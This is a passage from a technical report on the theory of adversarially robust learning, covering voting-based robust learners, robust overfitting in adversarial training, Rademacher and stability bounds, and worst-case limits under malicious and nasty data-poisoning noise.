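For each of the q failures, we choose one altered input zᵢ in U(xᵢ) that the vote gets wrong and keep it fixed for the rest of the proof, which counts subsets of the full sample.

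1. **The average number of errors is high.** Half of all subsets omit example i, and their classifiers are exactly the ones that voted when example i was left out. That vote was wrong at zᵢ, so at least half of these classifiers are wrong there, which is a quarter of all 2ⁿ. On average, then, h_A is wrong at q/4 or more of the q points.
2. **Many subsets make many errors.** Suppose a share g of the subsets give classifiers that are wrong at q/5 points or more. The average is then at most gq + (1 − g)q/5. For this to reach q/4, g must be at least 1/16.
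3. **There are few error patterns.** For each subset, note which of the q points h_A gets wrong. The points are fixed, so the Sauer–Shelah lemma allows at most (eq/d)^d different patterns when q is larger than d. Some pattern with q/5 or more errors must therefore come from at least 2ⁿ / (16(eq/d)^d) subsets.
4. **An error reveals an omission.** If A contains example i, RERM makes h_A right on all of U(xᵢ), including zᵢ. So an error at zᵢ means that A omits example i. All the subsets behind the pattern in step 3 omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets can do that.

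Steps 3 and 4 count the same subsets from below and from above. Together they give

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)^d

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially. At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16 × 163^d, so the inequality fails for every d ≥ 1. It also fails for every larger q, so q can't exceed 60d.

In step 3, voting avoids the obstacle that stops RERM. Against a single classifier, the attacker picks the altered input to suit that classifier, and the VC dimension doesn't limit the patterns of robust mistakes. Here the attacker has to fool the vote, so each zᵢ is fixed before the individual classifiers are analysed. All the classifiers are then evaluated on the same q points, and the VC dimension limits the patterns of mistakes they can make on a fixed set of points.

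This count also bounds the error on new data. The examples are independent draws from D, so testing on a left-out example is like testing on a new one, and the expected robust error is at most 60d/n. For d = 10 and 60,000 examples, the vote fails on at most 600 left-out examples, and the expected robust error is at most 1%. This holds for every class of VC dimension 10, including those for which the 2019 bound was 570%. Solving the inequality directly for d = 10 gives a tighter bound of fewer than 350 failures, or about 0.6%.

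An expected error of 1% is weaker than a 1% guarantee for the sample at hand. It implies only that the robust error is below 20% with 95% probability. To get a stronger guarantee, Hanneke and Shaeiri apply binomial bagging to the first t examples for every t from n/4 to n − 1 and take a majority of the resulting votes. The robust error is then of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n with probability 1 − δ, but they don't give a value for the constant.

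The bound also remains too loose to be useful for large classes. For the flat-boundary classifiers on CIFAR-10 images, where d is 3,073, 60d/n is 369% with 50,000 examples. Reducing it to 1% would take 18 million examples. For a deep network with millions of weights, the bound is as vacuous as the ordinary VC bound.

### When no classifier is perfect

Without a robustly perfect classifier, step 4 fails because RERM may be wrong on examples it has kept. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead compare kept and omitted examples. Let A be a random subset, and let M be the smallest number of robust mistakes that any classifier in H makes on the full sample. On the kept examples, h_A makes no more robust mistakes than that best classifier, so it makes at most M/2 on average. Its mistakes on the omitted examples measure the leave-one-out loss. Subtracting the kept count from the omitted count gives a sum with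 a random sign for each example, plus if A omits it and minus if A keeps it. Rademacher complexity measures this quantity, which is of order √(dn) for a class of VC dimension d. The total leave-one-out loss is therefore at most M plus a term of that order.

A cut-off of one half is too crude here, so the learner chooses one from the data. It averages the scores b(x) computed from initial segments containing between one third and two thirds of the sample, then uses the last third to find the cut-off with the fewest robust mistakes. The square-root term in the theorem gets its factor of rob\* from a refinement of the proof that leaves out a small part of the loss on each example.

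That factor matters when the best robust error is small. With 60,000 examples, d = 10, δ = 0.05 and rob\* = 5%, the margin over rob\* is about 0.35 percentage points if C is 1. The plain agnostic rate √((d + ln(1/δ))/n) would give about 1.5 points.

### How many times the learner must train

Montasser's algorithm resamples differently, drawing with replacement from a random initial segment of the data. The proof also differs. It starts from the fact that for a typical test example, whichever altered version the attacker picks, only a small share of the trained classifiers gets it wrong. Each classifier may fail on some altered version of that example, but different classifiers fail on different versions. For the agnostic setting, Montasser uses an older reduction that adds a factor of log² n under the square root. At 60,000 examples, this makes the margin about 11 times wider, ignoring constants.

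With 60,000 examples, exact binomial bagging would take 2^60,000 runs of RERM, but a random sample of subsets gives nearly the same vote. Montasser's learner needs of order d\* + ln(1/δ) runs in total. The sampled version of Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner needs slightly more than that for each of 45,000 initial segments. In both cases the runs are independent, so many machines can share the work, whereas the 2019 boosting method must run sequentially.

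Montasser also proved that the dependence on d\* is unavoidable for any learner that can use the class only through RERM. For d = 10, there are classes on which a learner limited to 2,046 runs of RERM has robust error above 20% with probability at least one third, no matter how many training examples it has. In ordinary learning, a vote of three classifiers achieves the optimal rate. Robust learning may need no more examples than ordinary learning, but it can need exponentially many training runs.

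Both papers are very recent. Hanneke and Shaeiri disclose that their main technical ideas came from extended work with the AI models ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5. The two papers prove the same rate for the realizable case by different methods, and the counting argument is easy to check by hand, so the result doesn't depend on trusting either paper alone.

### A distribution on which robustness does cost more

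An earlier paper, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), seems to contradict all this. It proves that robust learning can take far more examples than ordinary learning when the data come from two overlapping Gaussian clouds in p dimensions, one per label. According to Montasser and colleagues' summary, a constant number of examples is enough for ordinary learning, while robust learning needs at least on the order of √p / log p.

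A simple learner shows how such a gap arises. Suppose the clouds are centred on θ and −θ, where each coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and each coordinate of an input also carries noise somewhat smaller than p^(1/4). The learner flips the sign of the examples from the second cloud and uses the average of all the examples as the weights of a linear classifier. With a single example, these weights are mostly noise, but ordinary predictions are still good because the noise largely cancels and the weak signal accumulates when the classifier adds up p coordinates. An attacker who can shift every coordinate by a fixed amount will shift each one against the sign of its weight. All these shifts change the classifier's score in the same direction, even on coordinates where the weight is pure noise. Removing this advantage takes about √p examples, enough for averaging to reduce the noise in the weights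 to the size of the signal.

The two results are compatible because the 2026 theorem compares the worst cases of robust and ordinary learning, while the other result compares them on the Gaussian clouds. Linear classifiers in p dimensions have d = p + 1, so the theorem's bound is at least of order p/ε examples, and some distributions need that many even for ordinary learning. The clouds are much easier. For p = 3,072 and ε = 1%, ignoring constants, ordinary learning on the clouds takes about 1 example, the lower bound for robust learning is about 7, and the worst-case figure is over 300,000. Robust learning on the clouds can therefore need more examples than ordinary learning does there without exceeding the worst case for ordinary learning. Natural images aren't a worst case either, so the equality of the two worst cases doesn't predict how much extra data robust image classifiers need.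 In practice, adversarially trained networks often have a much higher robust error on test images than on training images, which is called robust overfitting.

### What the theorem requires

The theorem limits the distance from rob\*, but rob\* itself may be large. If every classifier in H is vulnerable on 40% of inputs, a learner that meets the guarantee can be just as vulnerable.

The limit of 60d failures holds for any robustly realizable sample, but turning it into a bound on expected error on new data requires clean, independent training examples, so that the left-out example and the new one come from the same distribution. An attacker who poisons part of the training set violates this requirement.

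The learner must also know the perturbation map and carry out RERM exactly. Step 4 of the proof fails if a classifier can be wrong near an example it trained on. Adversarial training of a deep network doesn't guarantee exact RERM, because its search for harmful changes can miss some. Neither 2026 paper gives an efficient way to carry out RERM. Montasser's result turns any efficient RERM procedure into an efficient robust learner, provided that d\* isn't too large. If the map is unknown but the learner can use an attack that finds a harmful change whenever one exists, Montasser's bound on the number of calls to the attack is polynomial in d and d\*. The bound also contains a factor called the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an opponent can force when examples arrive one at a time. This dimension is infinite even for threshold classifiers on a line.

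Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem covers only two labels, so it doesn't apply directly to the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The 2019 results extend to more labels when d is replaced by a generalisation of the VC dimension.

Far fewer examples may be enough for a particular perturbation map. Montasser and colleagues give the extreme case of an attacker who can turn any input into any other. Only a constant classifier can then be robust on an input, so in the realizable setting a single example determines which constant to choose, even for the class of all possible classifiers, whose VC dimension is infinite. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open what the right measure is for each combination of class and map.

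Finally, the output is a vote, which could mean storing and running thousands of networks. Some classes allow the learner to replace the vote with a single member. The projection number of such a class is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any collection of classifiers from the class, some member of the class agrees with the majority on every input where fewer than one in k of the collection disagree with it. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that a proper learner then needs on the order of (k d log k + ln(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting. For the class that defeats every proper learner, no finite k works, because a large enough vote is nearly unanimous for +1 on all the inputs for a given n, but no member returns +1 on all of them.

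### Competing with a larger radius

Tolerant learning, which Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner introduced in 2023, relaxes the goal. The attacker can move inputs by at most r, but the learner only has to match the lowest robust error that any classifier in H achieves at a larger radius, say 1.1r. This benchmark is easier to meet because increasing the radius never lowers a classifier's robust error.

Before the 2026 papers, tolerance was a way to avoid exponential bounds. According to Montasser, the best earlier tolerant bound, from Ashtiani and colleagues in 2025, multiplied d by a factor that grew with the number of input dimensions. For 3,072 dimensions and a tolerance of 10%, this factor is about 7,400. The new theorems remove the factor and need no tolerance. Their guarantee also covers the tolerant case, because a learner within ε of the best robust error at radius r is also within ε of the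 higher benchmark at 1.1r.

Tolerance still helps keep the learner simple. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that a modified RERM works for bounded perturbation sets under extra geometric conditions, and that the 2025 learners are "almost proper" and need no special structure in the class. But fully proper learning remains impossible in general with tolerance, even for classes of VC dimension one.

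## Robust bounds for neural networks and adversarial training

Binomial bagging needs a vote over many exactly trained classifiers, which is impractical for deep networks. Practitioners normally make an image classifier robust by adversarial training of a single network. They usually search for harmful changes with projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves each training image several small steps in the direction that raises the network's loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed range. Adversarial training can bring the robust error close to zero on the training images, while it stays above 50% on new images. Most attempts to bound this gap use either Rademacher complexity or algorithmic stability.

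### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked the robust test error of networks during adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, their attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They reduced the step size sharply after 100 and 150 epochs (passes through the data). The robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first reduction, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the robust loss on the training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and found it on every data set they tried.

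| Data set | Largest change per colour value | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Ordinary training rarely behaves like this, and practitioners usually train for as long as they can. Rice and colleagues tried smoother step-size schedules, networks of different sizes, penalties on large weights and several ways of varying the training images. None of these on its own clearly beat stopping early. Plain adversarial training with early stopping matched TRADES, a newer method whose reported robust error of 43.4% had seemed a substantial advance.

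The gap between training and test error is much larger than the late rise in test error. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports the gap for VGG-19, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, the network had a clean error of 0% on the training images and 10.45% on the test images. After adversarial training, its robust error was 0.02% on the training images and 58.92% on the test images, and its clean test error had risen to 26.34%. Better training methods from 2020 and 2021 reduce the robust gap to about 20 percentage points, but mainly by fitting the training images less closely. Their robust accuracy is around 80% on the training images and 60% on the test images.

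Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 229 models in *PRBench* and also found that adversarial training generalises worse than training on random perturbations, although it protects better against worst-case attacks. All these robust errors were measured by running attacks, so the true values could be higher.

### The worst change to a linear classifier

Adversarial Rademacher complexity replaces each classifier's ordinary loss with its worst loss over the allowed changes:

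R_r(H) = E[ max over f in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ · (largest loss of f within distance r of xᵢ) ]

The proof of the clean bound still works, because the worst-case loss is a function of a clean example and the clean examples are independent. The difficult part is calculating R_r(H). *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) does this for linear classifiers, as Khim and Loh did independently in the same year.

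Let the labels be +1 and −1, and let the classifier score an input with p coordinates by w·x. It is right when y(w·x) is positive. An attacker who can move each coordinate by r does the most damage by moving every coordinate in the direction that lowers y(w·x). That is against the sign of its weight if the label is +1, and with the sign if the label is −1. In both cases

smallest y(w·x′) = y(w·x) − r(|w₁| + … + |w_p|)

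The dual norm for this attack is the sum of the absolute weights, which, multiplied by the radius, gives the largest possible change in the score. If the attacker can instead move the whole input by a Euclidean distance r, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w.

The reduction is the same for every training example, so in the random-sign sum it is multiplied only by the average of the signs, which is typically about 1/√n. If w has length at most B, the absolute weights add up to at most B√p. With inputs of length at most X, the complexity is therefore at most

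(BX + rB√p) / √n

Yin and colleagues proved a lower bound that matches this up to a constant factor, so the dependence on p is unavoidable when the learner limits the length of w. It disappears if the learner limits the sum of absolute weights instead. In their experiments with linear classifiers on MNIST, a penalty on that sum reduced the robust gap.

For CIFAR-10 images with colour values between 0 and 1, r = 8/255 makes r√p about 1.7, while the length of an image can be up to 55, so for a fixed B the attack adds only a few per cent to the bound. If something similar held for deep networks, the radius alone couldn't explain why VGG-19 has a clean gap of 10 points after ordinary training and a robust gap of 59 after adversarial training. The weights would also have to be larger relative to the margin.

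### Why the proof breaks for deeper networks

The worst change to the input of a deep network has no known formula. It also disrupts the usual proof, which works one layer at a time, fixing the outputs of the earlier layers on the training images and then bounding what the next layer can do with them. Under attack, the worst image depends on the whole network, so changing only the last layer can change that image and therefore the outputs of all the earlier layers. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri avoided this problem in 2020 by analysing the best attack directly, but only for two-layer networks.

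Other researchers replaced the worst-case loss with a surrogate that is easier to analyse. For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues used a computable upper limit on the damage an attack can do. This gives a valid bound on robust error:

robust error ≤ surrogate error on the training sample + complexity of the surrogate + sampling term

But it doesn't bound the robust gap, because the surrogate error on the training sample could be large even if the network makes no robust mistakes there. Gao and Wang's 2021 surrogate, the loss under a one-step attack, may instead underestimate the robust error, since a stronger attack may do more damage. A bound on this loss therefore doesn't bound the robust error.

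### Comparing two networks at a single input

Xiao and colleagues' 2026 paper gives the first bound on the true adversarial Rademacher complexity of deep networks. Its proof uses a covering number, the size of the smallest list of functions such that every function in the class is close to one on the list. A class with a short list can't match random signs well. To build such a list, the proof must show that two networks with similar weights have similar worst-case losses, even though their worst inputs may differ.

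Take networks f and g with worst inputs x_f and x_g for the same training example, and suppose that f has the larger worst-case loss. Since x_g is the worst input for g, the loss of g at x_f is no larger than at x_g. Therefore

loss of f at x_f − loss of g at x_g ≤ loss of f at x_f − loss of g at x_f

Both terms on the right use the same input, which Xiao and colleagues call an intermediate adversarial example. The proof uses only the fact that x_f has length at most X + r, so it doesn't require a formula for x_f. The difference between the two losses then depends on how far apart the weights are in each layer, so a list that covers the possible weights also covers the worst-case losses.

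For a fully connected network with l layers and N weights, where M_j limits the Frobenius norm of layer j (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) and m is the margin, the theorem gives

R_r(H) ≤ (48/m) · (X + r) · √(N ln(3l)) · M₁M₂⋯M_l / √n

This form applies to changes measured by Euclidean distance. For changes to each colour value, X becomes the largest colour value and the bound gains a factor of √p. If every layer has width h, N is about lh², so the bound grows in proportion to h√(l ln l).

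The bound therefore depends on the weight count N again, although norm-based bounds were meant to avoid this. The theorem's constant makes the problem worse. A layer can stretch its input by at most the layer's norm, so a network can reach a margin of m only if X·M₁⋯M_l is at least about 0.7m. Even a one-layer classifier for CIFAR-10 has 30,720 weights, so with 50,000 images the bound on its complexity is at least 28, which is vacuous. For the VGG networks that Xiao and colleagues trained, the bounds exceed 10⁹.

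Part of this is unavoidable for bounds that use only these norms. Xiao and colleagues show that, for some activation function and data set, the complexity is at least of order (X + r)M₁⋯M_l/√n. A better proof might remove the dependence on width and depth but not the product of norms. Xiao, Sun and Luo's 2023 PAC-Bayes bound, restated in *S2O* (2026), uses the product of spectral norms instead. A layer's spectral norm is the most the layer can stretch an input, and it never exceeds the Frobenius norm. But this bound also has explicit factors for depth and width.

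The evidence is mixed on whether the formula can still explain which networks generalise badly. Across 88 VGG models, Xiao and colleagues found that adversarial training consistently increased the product of norms relative to the margin, which fits the larger gap and the loss of clean accuracy. Stronger penalties on the weights reduced the norms and improved generalisation, but they worsened the fit to the training data, and training failed completely with the strongest penalty. These results show a correlation within one family of networks, and norms have ranked networks poorly in broader comparisons on clean data. There is also little evidence that the gap grows with depth and width as predicted. *Concave Certificates* (2026) reports that making convolutional networks deeper or wider did not make the gap grow sharply after adversarial training on 1,000 MNIST images.

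*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) bounds the gap without using the weights. The bound depends on the Wasserstein distance between the training sample and the true distribution, which is the average distance probability must move to turn one into the other. With n examples in p dimensions, this distance generally shrinks like n^(−1/p). CIFAR-10 images have p = 3,072, so halving the distance takes 2^3,072 times as many examples. Real images may vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, which would improve the rate, but nobody has used this to calculate a useful bound for CIFAR-10.

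### Why the adversarial loss is only approximately smooth

The stability proof by Hardt and colleagues assumes that the loss is convex and smooth, so that SGD steps on shared examples don't move two runs further apart. The worst-case loss can still be convex, but it is no longer smooth.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and loss w·x, and an attacker can move the input x = 0 anywhere between −r and r. The worst-case loss is r|w|, whose slope is −r for negative w and +r for positive w. The slope jumps by 2r when w crosses zero, however small the change in w, because the worst input switches from one end of the range to the other.

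The same thing happens in general. Let h(θ) be the worst-case loss of a network with weights θ, let β be the smoothness constant of the ordinary loss, and let K limit how fast the ordinary loss's gradient in the weights changes as the input moves. Two networks with nearly equal weights may have worst inputs up to 2r apart, so

‖∇h(θ₁) − ∇h(θ₂)‖ ≤ β‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2Kr

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, call this property approximate smoothness. It becomes ordinary smoothness when the radius is zero. At any positive radius r, a step of size s on a shared example can increase the distance between the two runs by up to 2sKr.

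### Two stability bounds in one notation

Over T steps, these small separations add up to 2sKrT. Multiplying by L, which limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, gives Xiao and colleagues' 2022 bound for convex losses:

γ ≤ 2sL²T/n + 2sLKrT

The first term is the clean bound. The second grows with training time and doesn't depend on n.

Xing, Song and Cheng, in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (2021), treated the worst-case loss as having no smoothness at all and applied a general result for such losses, which gives a bound of order sL²√T + sL²T/n. The table compares the bounds with L = K = 1, s = 0.01, r = 8/255 and one pass through 50,000 examples, ignoring the unstated constant in the 2021 bound. The value of K is only illustrative.

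| Bound | Term that shrinks as n grows | Term that doesn't | Total after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt and colleagues, clean training | 2sL²T/n | none | 0.02 |
| Xing and colleagues, 2021 | sL²T/n | sL²√T | about 2.2 |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2022 | 2sL²T/n | 2sLKrT | about 31 |

An advantage of the 2022 bound is that it falls to the clean bound as r goes to zero, just as the real gap falls to the clean gap. The 2021 bound doesn't depend on r, so it is as large for an attacker who can barely change the input as for one who can change it a lot. But the 2021 bound grows more slowly with training time. With these constants, the 2022 bound is smaller after one pass through the training data only if r is below about half a colour level.

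More data doesn't improve either bound if the number of passes stays fixed, because T then grows in proportion to n. As a result, the term that doesn't contain n explicitly grows like √n in the 2021 bound and like n in the 2022 bound.

Xiao and colleagues also prove a bound for non-convex losses, which deep networks have, using step sizes that shrink in proportion to 1/t. This bound contains a similar term of about 2LKrT/β. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues derive a version for cross-entropy loss that keeps a term of this kind even at radius zero, so the term can't come from the attack alone.

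### Does the extra term describe a real effect?

Xiao and colleagues prove a partial lower bound. For some approximately smooth convex losses and some pair of samples that differ in one example, the expected distance between the two runs is at least of order

2Kr·s√T + sLT/n

So the runs can separate by an amount that doesn't shrink as n grows, although the proven rate is √T, not T. However, the theorem concerns the distance between the weights, and two networks with different weights can make the same predictions, so it doesn't show that the robust gap must be this large.

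For a linear classifier trained from zero weights, T steps of size s produce weights of length at most sLT. With s and T fixed, the Rademacher bound then limits the gap to order sLT(X + r√p)/√n, up to a constant for the loss. This bound goes to zero as n grows, while the stability term stays at 2sLKrT. For linear classifiers with enough data, the extra term therefore reflects the method of proof rather than the actual gap.

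With a fixed amount of data, it may still describe how the gap grows during training. Xiao and colleagues trained networks with a constant step size and radii from 2 to 10 colour levels. Once overfitting began, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii. The decline was roughly proportional to T at small radii and closer to √T at large ones.

The bound also offers a reason to stop early. If D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, the error that remains because training is unfinished includes a term D²/(sT), which falls with T while the stability terms rise. The sum is smallest at

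T = D / ( s√(2LKr + 2L²/n) )

With the constants above and D = 1, the optimum comes after about 400 steps, less than 1% of one pass. Rice and colleagues found the best point after more than 100 passes. The formula explains why an optimum might exist, but the optimum's location depends on constants that nobody knows for a real network. The same analysis gives a bound half as large when the weights are averaged over all of training, which practitioners already do to reduce robust overfitting. Wang, Liu and Gao later proposed a stability bound that depends on the training data, which makes it more relevant when the attacker has also poisoned that data.

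Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, extended the convex bound to networks of computers that each hold part of the data and repeatedly average their weights with their neighbours. For A computers with n examples each, the bound is

2sLT(Kr + L/(An))

Adding computers reduces the second term in the same way as adding data, but it does not remove the term with r. In a logistic regression test with ten computers and ten examples on each, the robust gap grew with both r and T. Well-connected computers had smaller gaps than isolated ones. The bound does not reflect this difference because it does not depend on how the computers are connected.

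### Stable classifiers need many parameters

Bounds based on norms get worse as the network gets larger. Von Berg and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion by measuring robustness directly. They define the class stability S of a classifier as the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different predicted label. Class stability is unrelated to the algorithmic stability of the training procedure.

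Their theorem assumes isoperimetry, a property of some high-dimensional distributions under which any function that changes slowly is nearly constant across most inputs. A uniform distribution on a sphere has this property. A classifier with a large S resembles a slowly changing function, so it can't follow random labels closely. For a finite class in which every classifier has class stability at least S, a union bound gives, under mild conditions on the classifiers, a Rademacher complexity of at most a constant times the largest of

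1/√n, (1/S)·√(c ln|H| / (np)), and 2 exp(−pS²/(8c))

where c measures how strongly the distribution concentrates. The logarithm of |H| is roughly proportional to the number of parameters N. The middle term therefore stays small in a very large class if the classifiers in it are stable enough.

The theorem also constrains networks that overfit. Suppose even the best classifier in the class has a noticeable population error, for instance because some labels are wrong. A network whose training error is much lower than that must have a small S unless N is large. If the network has about as many parameters as there are examples, S can be at most of order 1/√p. The network needs on the order of np parameters to fit the sample closely and have a class stability that doesn't shrink as p grows. For CIFAR-10 that is about 154 million parameters, or 13 times the size of ResNet-18. If the images vary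 in fewer independent ways, the requirement falls in proportion.

Von Berg and colleagues tested the prediction on networks of increasing width that fitted at least 99% of the training labels. Class stability rose with width and tracked test accuracy, but norms did not track test accuracy in the same way. However, they estimated distances with attacks, which can miss a closer point where the label changes. Test accuracy in their main CIFAR-10 experiment was also only about 50%.

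Having np parameters is necessary under these assumptions but doesn't guarantee stability. The theorem bounds ordinary error, and the average distance to the decision boundary can be large even if many inputs lie within r of it. So the theorem doesn't conflict with Rice and colleagues' finding that changing a network's size doesn't stop robust overfitting.

*Does Order Matter* (2026) connects the same line of work to the robust gap, for regression with squared loss. Suppose that noise in the labels makes a population loss of σ² unavoidable, and that a function's output changes by at most a per unit of distance. Then

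robust gap ≥ σ² − (√(clean training loss) + ar)²

With σ² = 0.1, ar = 0.1 and a perfect fit, the robust gap is at least 0.09. However, the same function's clean gap is at least 0.1, so this lower bound comes from fitting noise and would hold without an attacker.

### What a real network's owner can use

None of these bounds gives a usable number for an adversarially trained deep network. The Rademacher bound is over 10⁹ for VGG. The stability bounds require a value of K that holds for every setting of the weights, and with K = 1 the 2022 bound exceeds 100% within 4% of the first epoch. Von Berg and colleagues' theorem has an unspecified constant and depends on distances that are computationally hard to calculate exactly.

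The owner can still test the finished network on 10,000 held-out images, and Hoeffding's margin of 1.4 points applies to robust error as well as clean error. However, PGD finds only some of the images that an attacker could exploit, so the 58.92% measured for VGG-19 implies a population robust error of at least about 57.5% but gives no upper bound. Verification methods can prove that no allowed change alters a given prediction. Counting every image without such a proof as a mistake and adding 1.4 points gives a valid upper bound, but Rice and colleagues note that these methods don't always scale to large convolutional networks.

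## Poisoning that aims at the overall error

The bounds for adversarial training assume a clean training sample. Indiscriminate poisoning violates that assumption but does not change the test inputs. The basic bound for this attack can be proved in a few lines and is close to the best possible in the worst case.

### The price of a poisoned sample

Let S be the clean sample and S′ the poisoned one. Because they differ in at most a fraction η of the examples, the poisoning budget, every classifier f satisfies

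|err_S(f) − err_S′(f)| ≤ η

If the class has uniform convergence with margin ε on the clean sample, then

err_D(f) ≤ err_S(f) + ε ≤ err_S′(f) + η + ε

The learner never sees all of S, but the proof only requires that the examples in S were drawn independently from D. The bound therefore holds whatever examples the attacker inserts. These examples may lead the learner to choose a different classifier, but the margin ε applies to every classifier in the class.

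With a million classifiers and 50,000 images, ε is 1.3 percentage points. If η is 1%, a classifier that gets 2% of the poisoned sample wrong has a population error of at most 4.3%. The bound would be 3.3% if the sample were clean.

The excess error pays for η twice. Let f̂ be the classifier with the lowest error on S′ and f\* the one with the lowest population error. Then

err_D(f̂) ≤ err_S′(f̂) + η + ε ≤ err_S′(f\*) + η + ε ≤ err_D(f\*) + 2η + 2ε

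because the attacker can make f̂ look better than it is and also make f\* look worse. In the example the excess error is at most 4.6 points, up from 2.6.

The same step works for any clean bound that covers all classifiers at once, including compression bounds and PAC-Bayes bounds whose prior doesn't depend on the data. The 58% bound that Lotfi and colleagues obtained for a compressed network on CIFAR-10 would become 59% if the poisoned network fitted its data and compressed as well as the clean one.

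Bounds that use held-out data don't carry over in this way, because an attacker who has seen the whole data set can make the trained network depend on the held-out part. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, prove that a standard procedure, which trains several classifiers on separate parts of the data and picks the one that does best on a held-out part, can fail for this reason. They give a more careful procedure that works but needs more data.

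### Malicious noise and nasty noise

Learning theorists have studied two main models of this attacker:

- **Malicious noise**, which Valiant introduced in 1985, gives the attacker an independent chance η of replacing each example as it arrives. Luck decides which examples the attacker can replace.
- **Nasty noise**, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced in 2002, lets the attacker inspect the whole clean sample and then choose which examples to replace. Their number is random, with an average of ηn. The poisoning budget in this report is the same model with a fixed cap.

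Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that under malicious noise no learner can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η). Under nasty noise the limit is 2η. Both limits hold for deterministic classifiers under mild conditions on the class.

Both limits follow from a case with two inputs, one common and one rare. The class contains two classifiers that agree on the common input and disagree on the rare one, and either could be the true classifier. The attacker tries to make the training data look the same whichever one is true.

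Suppose first that the noise is malicious and that the rare input has probability w. Whenever the attacker can replace an example, it substitutes the rare input with the wrong label. The learner then sees the rare input with its correct label at rate (1 − η)w and with the wrong label at rate η. If w = η/(1 − η), these rates are equal whichever classifier is true, so more data can't help the learner tell which one is. Whichever label the learner picks for the rare input, it is wrong in one of the two cases, and its error is then w. For η = 1%, this is 1.01%.

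A nasty attacker can do the same to a rare input that has probability 2η. The attacker relabels each copy with probability one half, which changes ηn examples on average. The input again appears with each label at rate η, but the error is now 2η, or 2%.

The learner sees the same mixture of examples in both cases, but the attackers differ in which examples they overwrite. A malicious attacker mostly replaces copies of the common input and can't remove correct copies of the rare one. A nasty attacker removes a correct copy of the rare input and adds a false one with each change, so the same budget can hide the correct label of an input that is about twice as frequent.

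The nasty case also shows that the additive bound is tight. The learner misclassifies a fraction η of the poisoned sample and has a population error of 2η, which equals the poisoned training error plus η. A classifier that tosses a coin on the rare input would halve the error in both cases, and Blanc and colleagues note that randomised rules can beat the deterministic limits in general.

Both limits go to zero as η does, so a very small poisoning budget can raise the overall error only slightly. *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) shows that, for some problems, this protection can disappear if the attacker also alters test inputs.

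### What efficient algorithms can do

A learner that searches the whole class for the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on S′ has error of order η under both kinds of noise. That search usually takes far too long, and efficient algorithms with comparable guarantees exist only for some classes.

Linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin are the best-studied case. According to *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022), Awasthi, Balcan and Long found an efficient algorithm in 2014 that tolerates as much malicious noise as possible, up to constants, if the inputs follow a suitable distribution. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart extended the result to nasty noise in 2018. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) shows with a new analysis that the earlier algorithm also handles nasty noise almost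 optimally. The paper leaves open whether an efficient algorithm can do this from a single batch of data without many more examples.

Blanc and colleagues asked whether nasty noise is harder in general for efficient algorithms. If the learner has to work for every input distribution, it is hardly harder at all. They turn any efficient learner with error ε under malicious noise into one with error of about

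1.01 · (ε(1 − η) + η)

under nasty noise at the same rate. If ε is at the malicious limit η/(1 − η), this comes to 2.02η, almost exactly the nasty limit. The main idea is that removing examples amounts to changing the input distribution, and the learner has to cope with any distribution anyway.

The answer changes if the learner only has to handle one known distribution. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Blanc and colleagues construct classes that an efficient algorithm can learn with malicious noise at rate η, while no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at rate η/1,000. The same is true for any other factor in place of 1,000. In these classes, the labels of some inputs encode a secret that is needed to predict the remaining labels. A malicious attacker can only add examples that contradict the correct ones, so the learner can tell which bits are in doubt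 and repair the code. A nasty attacker replaces the correct examples, which leaves no contradiction. The code contains so few 1s that the attacker can turn them all into 0s, erasing the secret.

Blanc and colleagues describe these classes as artificial. They also show that the gap is at most a factor of about two for learners that ignore contradictory examples, as many natural algorithms do. Adding the same input once with each label doesn't affect the result of such a learner.

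### Planning for the worst distribution

The additive bound applies to zero–one loss. In *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, Bennouna and Van Parys (2022) derive a counterpart for other losses using distributionally robust optimisation, which evaluates a classifier by its highest average loss over a set of distributions. The set contains every distribution that could have produced the observed data after an attacker corrupted a fraction η of it.

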